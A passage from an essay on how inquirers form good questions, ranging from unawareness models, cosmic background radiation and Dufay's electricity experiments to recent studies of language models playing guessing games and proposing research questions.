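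Dekel and colleagues prove that the trouble is general. They assume three things about anyone who is unaware of a possibility: she does not know that it holds or know that she does not know it, she never knows that she is unaware of that particular possibility, and she is unaware of being unaware of it. For the man with the driveway, the proof runs like this:

1. He is unaware of the regulation, so he is also unaware of being unaware of it.
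2. He therefore does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of it.
3. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular thing, so "he does not know that he is unaware of it" is true in every state.
4. So there is something true in every state that he does not know.
5. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state. This contradicts line 4, so he cannot have been unaware of the regulation.

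Kumārila held that ignorant people can sometimes know they are ignorant. He was right about people who can state their question, but the man with the driveway cannot state his, and a standard model does not cover his case.

The obvious remedy is to drop the assumption in line 5. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, proposes a revised version that keeps the standard set of states. The revision has to be fairly drastic, however. Dekel and colleagues show that if people know even the trivial truths about things they are aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then anyone who is unaware of one thing is still unaware of everything and knows nothing.

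They suggest a different solution. In a standard model, the economist and the man describe the world using the same states. His descriptions should leave out the regulation, so that in the states he considers, it is neither true nor false that the city forbids his driveway. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a model in which several people can be unaware of different things. The model has a separate set of states for each vocabulary. If the economist describes whether the city allows the driveway and whether the builder finishes on time, she needs four states. The man needs only two, because he considers only whether the builder finishes on time. He can therefore be uncertain about the builder while being unaware of the regulation.

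This represents another person's unawareness well, but the economist cannot model her own unawareness the same way. She had to think of the regulation before she could leave it out of the man's states.

Another person can sometimes supply the missing concept. Dekel and colleagues note that a doctor fifty years before they wrote was unaware that AIDS was possible. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she did not know, and her unawareness would have become ordinary ignorance.

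### A questioner that leaves nothing out

In 2013 the computer scientists Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described an ideal questioner that never lacks the concepts it needs. Their universal knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an agent that acts and observes the results solely to learn what sort of environment it is in. Its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. It chooses the actions with the highest expected information gain over all these hypotheses together, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains. Most learning agents must both explore and collect rewards, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents can concentrate on exploring.

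An earlier version of the agent sought observations it could not predict, so noise distracted it. Suppose it can repeatedly toss a fair coin or press a button that reveals which of two environments it is in, where the environments have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit and pressing the button has only 0.81 bits, so this agent tosses the coin forever and learns nothing. The later agent presses the button, because tossing a coin it already knows is fair has an expected information gain of zero. An unpredictable answer is useful only if it depends on something the questioner wants to find out.

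This ideal agent is a clear counterexample to the strong claim. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long, the agent may initially give that program a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It knows almost none of the answer, yet it asks the most informative questions available. It also fully satisfies the modest claim, because its hypotheses cover everything that a program can express. In Le Verrier's place, it would have had a program for general relativity among its hypotheses from the start.

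No computer can run this agent exactly. Weighing its hypotheses would require determining what every program does, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever produce any output. Even if the agent considered only short programs, there would be too many to check. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, roughly the memory needed to store a twelve-letter word. A machine that read a billion billion of them every second would need 80,000 years to read them all.

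A bounded system therefore has to leave possibilities out, and it needs a way to add them later. The finder can include an entry like "somebody else" as a reminder that her list may be incomplete, but she can do little to test it, because it names no one whose handwriting she could compare with the letter. She can learn from a corrective answer that all eight names are wrong, and a persistent mismatch like the one between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits can suggest that something is missing. Neither provides the new candidate, which researchers have had to find in other ways.

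Finding a new name does not count as progress under expected information gain, either. Suppose the finder has only her eight names, each with a probability of 1/8, when a neighbour mentions Edith. If she now gives all nine people the same probability, her entropy rises from 3 bits to 3.17. By that measure she is worse off, even though she can now find the writer if it was Edith, which she could not do before.

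## Research in which the question came late

Researchers sometimes come across the missing possibility while working on something else. In *What is the question?*, Yanai and Lercher (2019) argue that late questions are normal in science. They say scientists often begin with a topic and some puzzling observations, and work for a long time before arriving at a good question. The scientists then publish a paper that opens with that question, as if they had started from it.

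Research in which the question came late is a problem for the view that inquiry begins with a question, but not obviously for the strong claim. People who arrive at a good question late may already have found most of the answer.

### Noise in an antenna

In 1963 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson began converting a horn-shaped antenna that Bell Laboratories no longer needed for satellite work. In *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, Wilson (1978) explains that he wanted the antenna for a problem left over from his doctorate. He had mapped radio waves from the Milky Way by measuring how much brighter it was than the sky on either side, but he didn't know how bright that sky was. Earlier measurements suggested that a large, faint halo of radio waves surrounds the galaxy, and he hoped to measure it.

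Radio astronomers describe the strength of such noise by the temperature of an object that would emit the same amount. The halo should have been strong enough to detect at a wavelength of 21 cm, but below 0.1 K at 7 cm. Penzias and Wilson measured at 7 cm first to check that their equipment worked, because they expected to find nothing there.

With the antenna pointing straight up, Penzias and Wilson expected 3.3 K of noise, 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 1 K from the antenna's walls and the ground. They measured about 7.5 K by comparing the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium, and no error in the reference could explain the whole difference. So they began to ask what was wrong with the antenna, and over the next year they went through the possibilities.

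| Suspected source | What they found |
|---|---|
| The atmosphere | Its noise grew as they tilted the antenna towards the horizon, by the amount they had allowed for |
| Human activity | Pointing the antenna at New York City made no special difference |
| The Milky Way | It should have added only about 0.02 K, and that would have varied across the sky |
| Pigeon droppings in the horn | Evicting the birds and cleaning up reduced the noise only slightly |
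| Riveted joints | Covering them with aluminium tape made little difference |
| Something in the solar system | The noise stayed the same as the Earth moved around the Sun |
| Particles from a nuclear explosion in 1962 | The noise did not fade |

By 1965 they were in what Bromberger called a p-predicament, like the jailers who could not think of any way the prisoner could have got rid of the dirt.

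Then Penzias happened to mention the noise to Bernard Burke, a physicist at MIT, who had heard about theoretical work at Princeton. P. J. E. Peebles, a member of Robert Dicke's group there, had calculated that if the universe was once extremely hot, radiation left over from that time should still fill it. The group was already building equipment to look for this radiation. After Dicke and his colleagues visited and checked the measurements, the two teams published side by side. Penzias and Wilson reported unexplained noise of 3.5 K, give or take 1 K, and left the cosmology out of their paper because they thought their measurement might outlast the theory.

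People could ask about the temperature of the leftover radiation without having the answer. The Princeton group asked about it without having measured it, and with a poor idea of what it was. Peebles put it between 10 and 15 K, and the true figure is about 2.7 K. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted 5 K in 1949. Penzias and Wilson had measured the temperature before they knew there was anything of the kind to ask about, which seems at first to fit the strong claim well, but they lacked only the idea that prompts the question.

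Their own question was better than it looks. "What is wrong with the antenna?" falsely presupposes that something was wrong with it, but they were also asking more broadly where the extra noise came from. That question had a true presupposition, that there was extra noise, and an important answer that could be found. They asked it when their list of possible answers did not include the right one.

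Penzias and Wilson did need a precise expectation of how much noise they should find. Wilson points out that two earlier teams at Bell Laboratories had also found about 3 K too much noise in their receivers, but in both cases the excess was smaller than the possible error, so nobody paid it much attention. Another hint came in 1941, when an astronomer calculated a temperature of 2.3 K for certain molecules in space. Nobody explained why they were not colder until after the discovery. The excess puzzled Penzias and Wilson because they had accounted for the other sources of noise closely enough to know that something was left over. This is good evidence for the modest claim.

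### Dufay's two electricities

Penzias and Wilson understood the right answer as soon as they heard it, but researchers in a new field may lack the concepts to state an answer, or even to describe what they see. Steinle (2022), in *Entering New Fields*, calls experiments done in this situation exploratory. Researchers change one condition after another, see which ones make a difference, and look for a rule, rather than setting out to test a theory.

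Charles Dufay, a French chemist who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, worked like this in 1733. "Electricity" then meant the power of amber, glass and some other materials to attract light objects after being rubbed, and nearly everyone thought it was a single thing.

| What Dufay knew | What he asked next |
|---|---|
| Some materials become electric when rubbed, and others seem not to | Which materials can become electric? |
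| Nearly all of them can, and a few researchers say that electric bodies also repel things | Is the repulsion real? |
| It is real | When do electric bodies attract, and when do they repel? |
| An electric body attracts one that is not electric, makes it electric, and then repels it | What happens with other combinations of bodies? |
| There are two kinds of electricity | Which kind does each material take on? |

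To answer the first question, he heated and rubbed stones, woods and, as *Handout #2* quotes him, "everything that I have made trial of". He had to rub some hardwoods until they were almost brown. Materials that earlier researchers had listed as not electric needed only more warmth or drying. The main exceptions were metals and soft or liquid substances.

Dufay had more trouble finding a rule for attraction and repulsion. He varied the size and material of the bodies, the distance between them, how strongly he electrified them and what else was nearby, and for a long time he found no general pattern. The rule in the fourth row covered only pairs in which one body had electrified the other. Then he used the repulsion from a rubbed glass tube to make a piece of gold leaf hover above it, and brought a third electric body near the leaf. A piece of glass also repelled the leaf, but a piece of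 copal, a resin, attracted it.

This made no sense if there was only one kind of electricity. After many more trials, Dufay proposed that there were two, which he called vitreous (from glass) and resinous. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. This rule covered all his results, and the earlier rule turned out to be a special case of it. Today we call the two kinds positive and negative.

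Dufay wrote that "Chance has thrown in my way another principle", according to the translation in *A History of Science*. People now call this serendipity, or finding something valuable while looking for something else. But luck played only a limited part, because he was already bringing third bodies near the gold leaf as one of many planned variations. The copal surprised him because he had expected electric bodies to repel the leaf. Someone without that expectation would have seen the leaf move but had no reason to find it unusual.

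Dufay could ask when electric bodies attract and when they repel without the concept of two electricities, just as Le Verrier could ask about Mercury without the concept of curved spacetime. But Dufay could not have asked his last question at the start, because he did not yet have the concept of two electricities. Nobody else had it either, so he worked it out by experimenting, whereas Lek would have had to learn from Answerer. This is encouraging for a bounded system that is short of concepts, provided it can experiment.

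A more drastic case came in 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a compass needle. According to Steinle's *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), researchers all over Europe could easily repeat the experiment, but most could not state the result in general terms. They were used to describing forces as attractions and repulsions, and the needle's motion did not seem to be either. Some took half a page to describe the positions of the battery, wire and needle by compass directions, and each description applied to only one arrangement.

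Within about a year and a half, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had each developed suitable concepts. Ampère described forces that act at a distance between tiny pieces of electric current, and Faraday described lines of force that fill the space between bodies. The two schemes were incompatible, though both men were responding to the same discovery and each knew something of the other's work. Researchers can therefore learn from an experiment that they need new concepts without learning which ones, and the concepts they choose will affect what they ask next.

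### Art students who looked for a problem

Historical cases cannot show whether starting without a clear question is a good strategy in general. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied something close to this in 1964, as Sawyer describes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. They gave 31 art students, one at a time, a choice of 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to arrange some of the objects on a table and draw them.

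About half chose their objects quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour completing it. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, erased what they had drawn and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. The researchers described the first group as solving a problem and the second as finding one. Art experts judged the second group's drawings more original and more attractive.

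Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them. Those who had spent longer finding a problem were much more successful as artists, by measures such as sales and gallery shows. Of the 11 who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether.

The students who began quickly seemed to know what they would draw before they started, so they already had most of the answer. If the strong claim held for drawing, we would expect them to have done better. But a still life has no correct answer, and finding something worth drawing is only loosely like finding a question about electricity.

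The study also does not show that exploring caused the success. The researchers did not tell anyone how to work, so the students who explored may have differed in other ways, such as their commitment to art or their ability to live on a low income. The experts may also have preferred the kind of work that exploring produces. HKU's *Problem finding in art* describes them as five professors at the Art Institute, and Sawyer says the students attended its school. If that school rewarded experimentation, the same preference could have influenced both the professors' judgments and the students' early careers.

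### A gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), the biologists Yanai and Lercher describe an experiment in which they assigned people to different conditions. They think that a scientist testing one idea may overlook others. They made up a dataset with the body mass index and one day's step count for each of 1,786 people, and gave it to students in two files, one for men and one for women.

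One group of students had three hypotheses to test: that men and women took different numbers of steps on average, that women who took more steps had a lower body mass index, and that men who took more steps had a higher one. They also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla waving.

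Among the 33 students in the comparison, those without hypotheses had 4.8 times the odds of finding the gorilla. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but odds and probabilities are different. If 25% of the students with hypotheses found it, for example, their odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.8 gives a probability of 62%, about two and a half times as high.

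A difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.034), but 33 students is a small sample, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The students with hypotheses also had more to do, so some may have skipped the plot because they ran out of time or patience, not because a hypothesis narrowed their attention. A second comparison, of 44 students, gives some support to this explanation. Those with hypotheses seemed more likely to give up early or never start, although that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.21).

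In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) doubt that the experiment has anything to do with discovery. They argue that a gorilla in a plot of health data is as irrelevant to a health researcher as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Everybody already knows what a gorilla looks like, whereas a scientific discovery is usually something nobody has seen before. They also compare the experiment to a magic trick, because the experimenters hide something, distract people with a task, and then reveal what they missed.

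Felin and colleagues' main objection is that nobody explores data without a hypothesis. Someone has to decide what to measure, such as steps rather than shoe size, and that choice requires some idea of what there is to find. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 because they knew from theory what to look for and what sort of instrument to build. Felin and colleagues also mention a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla on the scans, though it was 48 times the size of a nodule. They think the radiologists would have found it if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual, so people notice things because of the question they have in mind.

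Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they meant to distract the students, because they wanted to know whether a hypothesis distracts people. They used the gorilla only to tell who had plotted the data. Plotting is an elementary step that can reveal clusters, outliers and misleading trends, so it matters whether people skip it. This reply deals well with the complaint about irrelevance, but it also makes the finding more modest, since the experiment measured whether students took a first step towards a discovery and not whether they could make one.

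Yanai and Lercher answer the main objection by accusing their critics of stretching the word "hypothesis" to cover every thought a scientist has. They themselves use it to mean an idea that someone sets out to test. They had already said in their first article that researchers can't notice anything surprising without a detailed picture of what is normal.

The two sides then argued over a case from the work of one of the critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. In 1979 researchers found an electric current in heart cells that behaved so oddly that they named it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher say the oddity came from the data, because the researchers had not set out to test for it. *Data bias* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021), which Noble co-wrote, replies that the current was odd only in light of an existing model of heart rhythm. The model predicted that the current would reverse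 direction under certain conditions, but the current kept increasing. Many other currents in the body do the same, and researchers don't consider them odd.

Noble's side seems right about the current, as Dufay's copal and Wilson's 3.3 K also suggest. But this does not show that the researchers had a hypothesis in the narrower sense, and the disagreement is now largely about what "hypothesis" means. Both sides accept the modest claim that people need background knowledge to be surprised, and neither says that they must already favour the right answer. The practical question is whether giving people a specific idea to test makes them less likely to look for anything else, and the gorilla study offers weak evidence that it does.

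### How a poor question leads to a better one

Science may not need to start with many good questions if researchers can improve the ones they have. They ask a question using the concepts available, get a result, and use whatever is surprising about it to ask a better question.

Yanai and Lercher give an example from cancer research. One of them worked with a team that first asked whether tumour cells pass through a series of known states as a tumour develops. The data gave little sign of this, but the team noticed cells in an unusual state that nobody had described well. They collected more data to check whether the state was real, then asked what it did in the tumour.

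The finder of the letter could discover the ambiguity in "wrote" in the same way, as long as her first question was sensible, even if it was not the right one. If the handwriting is Ben's but the letter describes a holiday that only Clara went on, the finder can then ask why Ben held the pen.

The biologist Uri Alon, as Yanai and Lercher report, calls the middle of this process "the cloud". A researcher sets out from A expecting to reach B, but obstacles push her off course until neither A nor B makes sense any more. If things go well, she comes out at another place, C, with a question she could not have planned. When a student told Alon he was very confused, Alon congratulated him on reaching the cloud.

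Their collection of improved questions also includes a case that partly supports the strong claim. Many bacteria have stretches of DNA called CRISPR, in which a short sequence repeats with different "spacers" in between. The question "Why do bacteria have CRISPR?" was too general to guide research. Francisco Mojica asked instead what the spacers' similarity to known DNA sequences revealed about their function. The spacers turned out to be copies of DNA from viruses, which bacteria use to recognise and destroy those viruses when they attack again.

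Anyone who can ask Mojica's question has already noticed that the spacers resemble something, which is a large part of the answer. If a good question must indicate where to find its answer, then good questions do tend to come late and contain much of what the researcher has found, as the blackbody problem did by the autumn of 1900. But people could ask the general question about CRISPR while knowing almost nothing about what CRISPR does, and it was still good by the definition used here, because it had a true presupposition and an important answer that somebody could find. The strong claim fits the last question in such a series much better than the first.

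Each new question still needs some concepts and presuppositions, as the modest claim says, but earlier results can supply them, so the person does not need them all at the start. The recognition claim again holds more in some cases than in others. Dufay knew he wanted a rule that covered every case of attraction and repulsion, and he could tell when he had one. Alon's student in the cloud may not know what would count as an answer until he has found a new question.

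### The cases nobody writes about

The next question may be no better, because people who look at data without a particular idea in mind will find many patterns that mean nothing. With 20 unrelated measurements there are 190 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about nine or ten pairs will seem related by chance. Yanai and Lercher accept this and say that researchers must test any ideas that come from exploring data. The test requires new data, since the pattern that suggested an idea cannot also confirm it.

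It is hard to say how often a late question leads to a useful result. Yanai and Lercher compare a 1997 list of the top five open problems in the life sciences with a 2015 list of the five biggest discoveries of the previous 25 years, and find very little overlap. This is weak evidence that experts do not foresee the most important questions, because the lists are short and several of the discoveries, such as the cloning of Dolly the sheep and robotic limbs that people control with their brains, are technical achievements that nobody would put on a list of open problems. People who worked directly on one of the 1997 problems, how to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, have since made enormous progress.

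Published research is also a misleading sample, in two opposite ways. Researchers tidy up the story in ordinary papers, which hides questions that came late. Famous accidents, on the other hand, get too much attention because they succeeded and make good stories. One unexplained noise turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe, but a great many others must have been equipment faults, and the researchers who spent a year on those have seldom had a reason to write about it.

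This does not weaken the case against the strong claim, which one clear exception is enough to refute. But it matters to anyone deciding whether to begin with a clear question or an open mind, because that choice depends on how often each approach fails. Even the near misses come from a biased sample. Wilson lists the earlier teams who saw the same excess noise only because he and Penzias later explained it, and nobody can make such a list for a discovery that no one has made.

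## AI systems that form questions, 2025 and 2026

The historical record leaves out most of the questions that led nowhere, but researchers who study AI systems can save every question a system asks. Most of their experiments use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text.

These experiments test two abilities. In some, the researchers fix the answer in advance and see how efficiently a model can find it, as if it had to work out which of eight people wrote a letter. In others, a model gets a field of research, or only a broad theme, and has to come up with a question worth asking.

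### Guessing objects and cities

In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) gave one language model the name of an everyday object, such as an abacus, and had another try to identify it in at most 50 questions. The guesser never saw the list of 858 possible objects. A third model rejected questions that broke the rules, such as "What is the object?"

The guesser, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, won 39.4% of its games. It wasted many questions on small variations, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. So Hutson and colleagues tried other rules.

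| Rule for the guesser | Games won | Average questions in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions only | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| Any questions | 39.4% | 23.3 |
| Never the same type of question twice in a row | 80.0% | 12.6 |
| Open-ended questions only, except for guesses | 97.4% | 8.3 |

The model knew as much about everyday objects when it won 39% of its games as when it won 97%, so the relevant knowledge that the modest claim requires was not enough. (Two of the researchers played the game themselves and won 96% of the time, and two volunteers won 89%.)

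The last row overstates how much the model's questioning improved, because the guesser also received more information each turn. "What is it made of?" gets a fuller reply than "Is it metal?" Even a perfect questioner with the list would need an average of 9.8 yes-or-no questions to identify one of 858 equally likely objects, but the model needed only 8.3 open-ended ones. The ban on repeats is better evidence that the questioning improved, because it did not require questions with fuller replies.

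Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, played a similar game with the world's 40 largest cities and up to 30 yes-or-no questions. They varied whether the guesser saw a list of the cities that were still possible, and whether it reasoned in writing before each question. These are the results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3:

| Guesser | Games won with the list | Games won without the list |
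|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no reasoning | 100% | 10% |
| Larger model, reasoning | 100% | 93% |
| Smaller model, no reasoning | 77% | 8% |
| Smaller model, reasoning | 100% | 94% |

The larger model had surely come across all 40 cities in its training, so the list mainly showed it which answers were possible. Reasoning probably helps because the model can write down which cities remain. But it isn't the only way to succeed, since Llama 3.1 8B won 81% of its games with neither the list nor written reasoning.

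Without the list or reasoning, the smaller Qwen model asked informative questions but, oddly, usually failed to use the answers. Its questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty about the city, yet it named the city in only 8% of games.

Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at the questions that the reasoning models considered but did not ask. Without the list, the larger model considered about eight per turn and chose the best one a quarter of the time. The researchers scored each question by what it would have revealed about the actual city, so a lucky guess such as "Is it Tokyo?" scores highly. When the model had the list, its best candidates averaged 1.4 bits by this method, although no yes-or-no question can have an expected gain of more than 1 bit. The model had no way to predict which guesses would be lucky, so these figures don't show that it chooses badly, or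 that it has the opposite weakness to the human Battleship players, who could recognise good questions but seldom thought of them.

### Knowing how much is missing

A guesser always knows what it is looking for, but in ordinary requests the first difficulty is often noticing that something is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, wrote problems that leave out one or more facts needed to solve them, and let models ask for those facts.

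In the logic problems, the models wrongly treated the given facts as sufficient in only 0.6% of cases. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set of missing facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many were missing helped only a little. The models answered correctly when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so they could reason well enough to solve the problems.

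Kumārila argued that people can know they are ignorant. The models could also detect that they lacked information, but they misjudged how much they lacked and often stopped asking too early. Models that asked for something irrelevant and then for something relevant ended up with enough information nearly as often as models that started well.

The order of questions mattered in problems based on medical guidelines. For example, a doctor should find out whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even when they eventually asked for all the information. This is a practical version of Hintikka's rule about presuppositions.

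### Imitating an ideal questioner

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tried to improve the questions Llama 3.1 8B asks by training it to imitate thousands of games played by a program they wrote. The program keeps a probability for each possible answer, updates these probabilities after every reply, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

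| Task | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden logic circuits in 18 questions | 0% solved | 93% solved | 100% solved |
| Recommend a film after ten questions about a viewer's taste (0 is the best film, 1 the worst) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Guess which of 40 words is the secret one | 32.0 attempts | 3.4 attempts | 2.3 attempts |

The choice of questions made a large difference. In one version of the circuit task, the model copied only the teacher's questions and final answers. It solved 92% of problems after learning from this teacher, but 50% after learning from one that asked random questions.

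Copying the questions was not always enough. In the film task, a model trained this way found the viewer's favourite film only 8.5% of the time. A program that did the correct calculation on the same questions and replies succeeded much more often, so the model had often gathered useful information. When the training examples also included the teacher's current beliefs and its score for each film, the model learned to write these down too, and its success rate rose to 34.5%.

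Li and colleagues then trained models on two of the tasks and tested them on the third. In all three combinations, the models did no better on the unfamiliar task than an untrained model. They had learned a procedure for each kind of problem rather than a general ability to ask good questions.

The teacher also needs somebody to give it the possible answers and say how each reply bears on them, which is the part that Lek and Meno could not do. A small model may be a poor test of what can transfer, and Li and colleagues trained only one model under each condition. But so far this evidence favours a fairly specific version of the modest claim, in which a questioner needs to know how its particular answer space works.

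### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) carried out all the experiments.

The 24 experts had research experience related to their problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the failures of small, older models in guessing games as a limit on AI systems in general.

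Opus may have chosen better experiments because it already had a better idea of the results, as a defender of the strong claim could argue. The efficiency score can't rule this out, because it does not separate a model's expectations from its skill at choosing tests. But as with the four letter writers, a good prior is not necessarily most of the answer.

The experts and the models also worked on problems that somebody else gave them. Opus beat the experts at what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, or "choosing how to climb the mountain", as distinct from strategic taste, which is choosing the mountain.

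### Letting later papers grade the questions

Strategic taste is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the questions that scientists ought to be asking. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tries to get around this by going back in time. His test has five steps:

1. Choose a date. Mao used the end of 2020 and research on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system.
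2. Generate questions using only papers published by then.
3. Freeze the wording, so that nobody can adjust it to fit later discoveries.
4. Collect papers from after the date, and have software find the eight whose titles and abstracts are most similar to each question.
5. Have a language model judge whether those papers answer the question, partly address it, ask it without resolving it, or ignore it. The model also judges whether they support or refute the claim behind the question.

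A question counts as engaged unless the later papers ignore it. Mao compared several ways of producing questions. In the most interesting one, a simple program finds two papers that take opposite positions on the same planet, for instance because one reports a chemical that the other fails to find. A language model then phrases the conflict as a question. Śabara likewise traced inquiry to conflicting beliefs.

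| Source of the questions | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Most-cited papers, fixed template | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Open questions listed by astronomers | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| Direct request to a language model | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting papers, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting papers, phrased by a language model | 74% | 39% | 13% |

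Each row covers 125 questions, except that the program could find only 49 open questions in the astronomers' abstracts.

The 73% for random papers means engagement is a very weak sign of quality. In an active field, somebody will probably do work related to almost any question on a current topic. By this measure, the questions from conflicting papers do no better than those from random papers, and the direct request does best because it produces broad questions. The judging was also generous, since the model still found engagement 20% of the time when Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question.

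Random questions also had an 11% chance of being answered, so the 15% for the direct request could easily be luck. The 39% for conflicting papers is much higher than either and is the main evidence that looking for disagreements works. However, questions made from the same conflicts with a fixed template were answered only 25% of the time, which is not clearly better than 15%. The rest of the gain came from phrasing, and it may partly reflect how easy the questions were to grade. About 95% of the phrased questions named a particular planet or other object, compared with 5% of those from the direct request, and it is easier to tell whether a paper has answered a specific question than a broad one.

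The program's higher answer rate also doesn't show that its questions are better than astronomers'. Only 22% of astronomers' own open questions were answered, perhaps because important questions take longer than five years to settle.

The difference in refuted premises, 16 questions against none, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mao considers a refuted premise the most valuable outcome, because it means that a question uncovered a mistake in the literature. One example comes from a separate set of ten questions, for which people had checked the conflicts by hand. A 2017 paper had reported surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b, and the question was whether the planet really had so little or the result was an artefact of the analysis. By 2025 three new analyses had found a normal amount of water.

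This question was good even though the premise was false, because it assumed only that the low reading was either real or an artefact. An early draft had taken the reading for granted, and people rewrote it before the freeze. Gertrude's question about Russell needed the same repair. The editors already knew about research published after 2020, so hindsight may have helped them.

The method also had a built-in advantage in reaching 13%, because when two papers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and whoever settles the matter will refute something. A broad question about how planets form clouds contains no specific claim to refute. The figure therefore shows that the method can find disputed claims, but is weaker evidence that it can predict which ones will be refuted. Many apparent contradictions also turn out not to be real when checked. In an earlier project, *Evidence-Based Scientific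 Question Discovery* (2026), a reviewer looked at 16 promising pairs of claims and found just one real contradiction, over whether winds on another planet blow at about 8 or 1.7 kilometres per second.

The most damaging finding is how little the graders agreed. Mao and a professional annotation team each graded 90 questions without knowing which method had produced them, and they chose the same label less than half the time. Their kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 39% and the 15% therefore mean little on their own, because another careful reader might have produced very different figures.

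The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, since one judge graded all the methods. Conflicting papers beat the direct request on answers under each of three AI judges, and on refutations under two; the third never used that label. But using the same judge for every method does not remove a bias towards sharp either-or questions. Agreement between AI judges does not show that their grades are right either, since two of the newest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other and only 0.21 with the professional team.

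The language model that wrote the questions was trained on many papers from after 2020, so it might have memorized the answers. To check this, Mao repeated the test with other dates, including the end of 2024, which is after the model's training data ended. For that date, about 10% of the questions from conflicting papers had their premise refuted, the same as for earlier dates, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. Mao has also frozen 200 new questions, which he plans to grade in 2031 using papers from 2027 to 2030.

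If the ranking holds up, it is a problem for the strong claim. The program finds the conflicts without judging which paper is right. It needs the names of planets and chemicals and a way to spot opposite findings, which is what the modest claim would lead us to expect. Astronomers had already narrowed each question to two answers, as a defender of the strong claim could point out, but the purpose of each question was to find out which of the two is right.

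### Asking judges instead of waiting

Other researchers ask judges to grade the questions instead of waiting years for a grade. Wang (2026), in *FirstResearch*, requires a language model to write a certificate for each question it proposes, listing its assumptions, a hypothesis, an observation that would refute the hypothesis, and the smallest experiment that could decide the matter. This turns the recognition claim into a rule, because the model has to write down what would count as an answer.

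On ten topics, all about AI agents, an AI judge gave these questions an average of 4.76 out of 5, against 4.32 for the best of three rival methods. Without certificates, the score fell to 0.92. But the judge was grading qualities such as falsifiability and derivation from first principles, which the certificate requires, so some of the drop was inevitable. No human experts graded the questions.

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did use human experts. Language models proposed the biggest scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the biggest questions for 2026. In the final round for the field of AI, ten professors and 30 AI voters each had ten votes to spread over 30 candidates. The distance between the two groups' votes, where 0 means identical, was 0.209 for past breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions. One proposal, on building evaluation standards that reflect AI systems'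 real-world reliability, got seven votes from the professors and none from the AI voters.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI is good at recognising past achievements but that judging future questions still needs people. The evidence for this is thin. In an earlier round with 30 graduate students and 70 AI voters, the two groups were slightly further apart on breakthroughs (0.394) than on questions (0.370). The AI voters were also all GPT-5 playing different experts, so their votes were not independent.

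Disagreeing with experts doesn't prove that a voter has poor judgment, because experts also disagree with each other. Anthropic built a test of research taste from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, looking for pairs on which people agree. It still estimates that a human researcher would match the preferred choice only 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Agents that choose what to study

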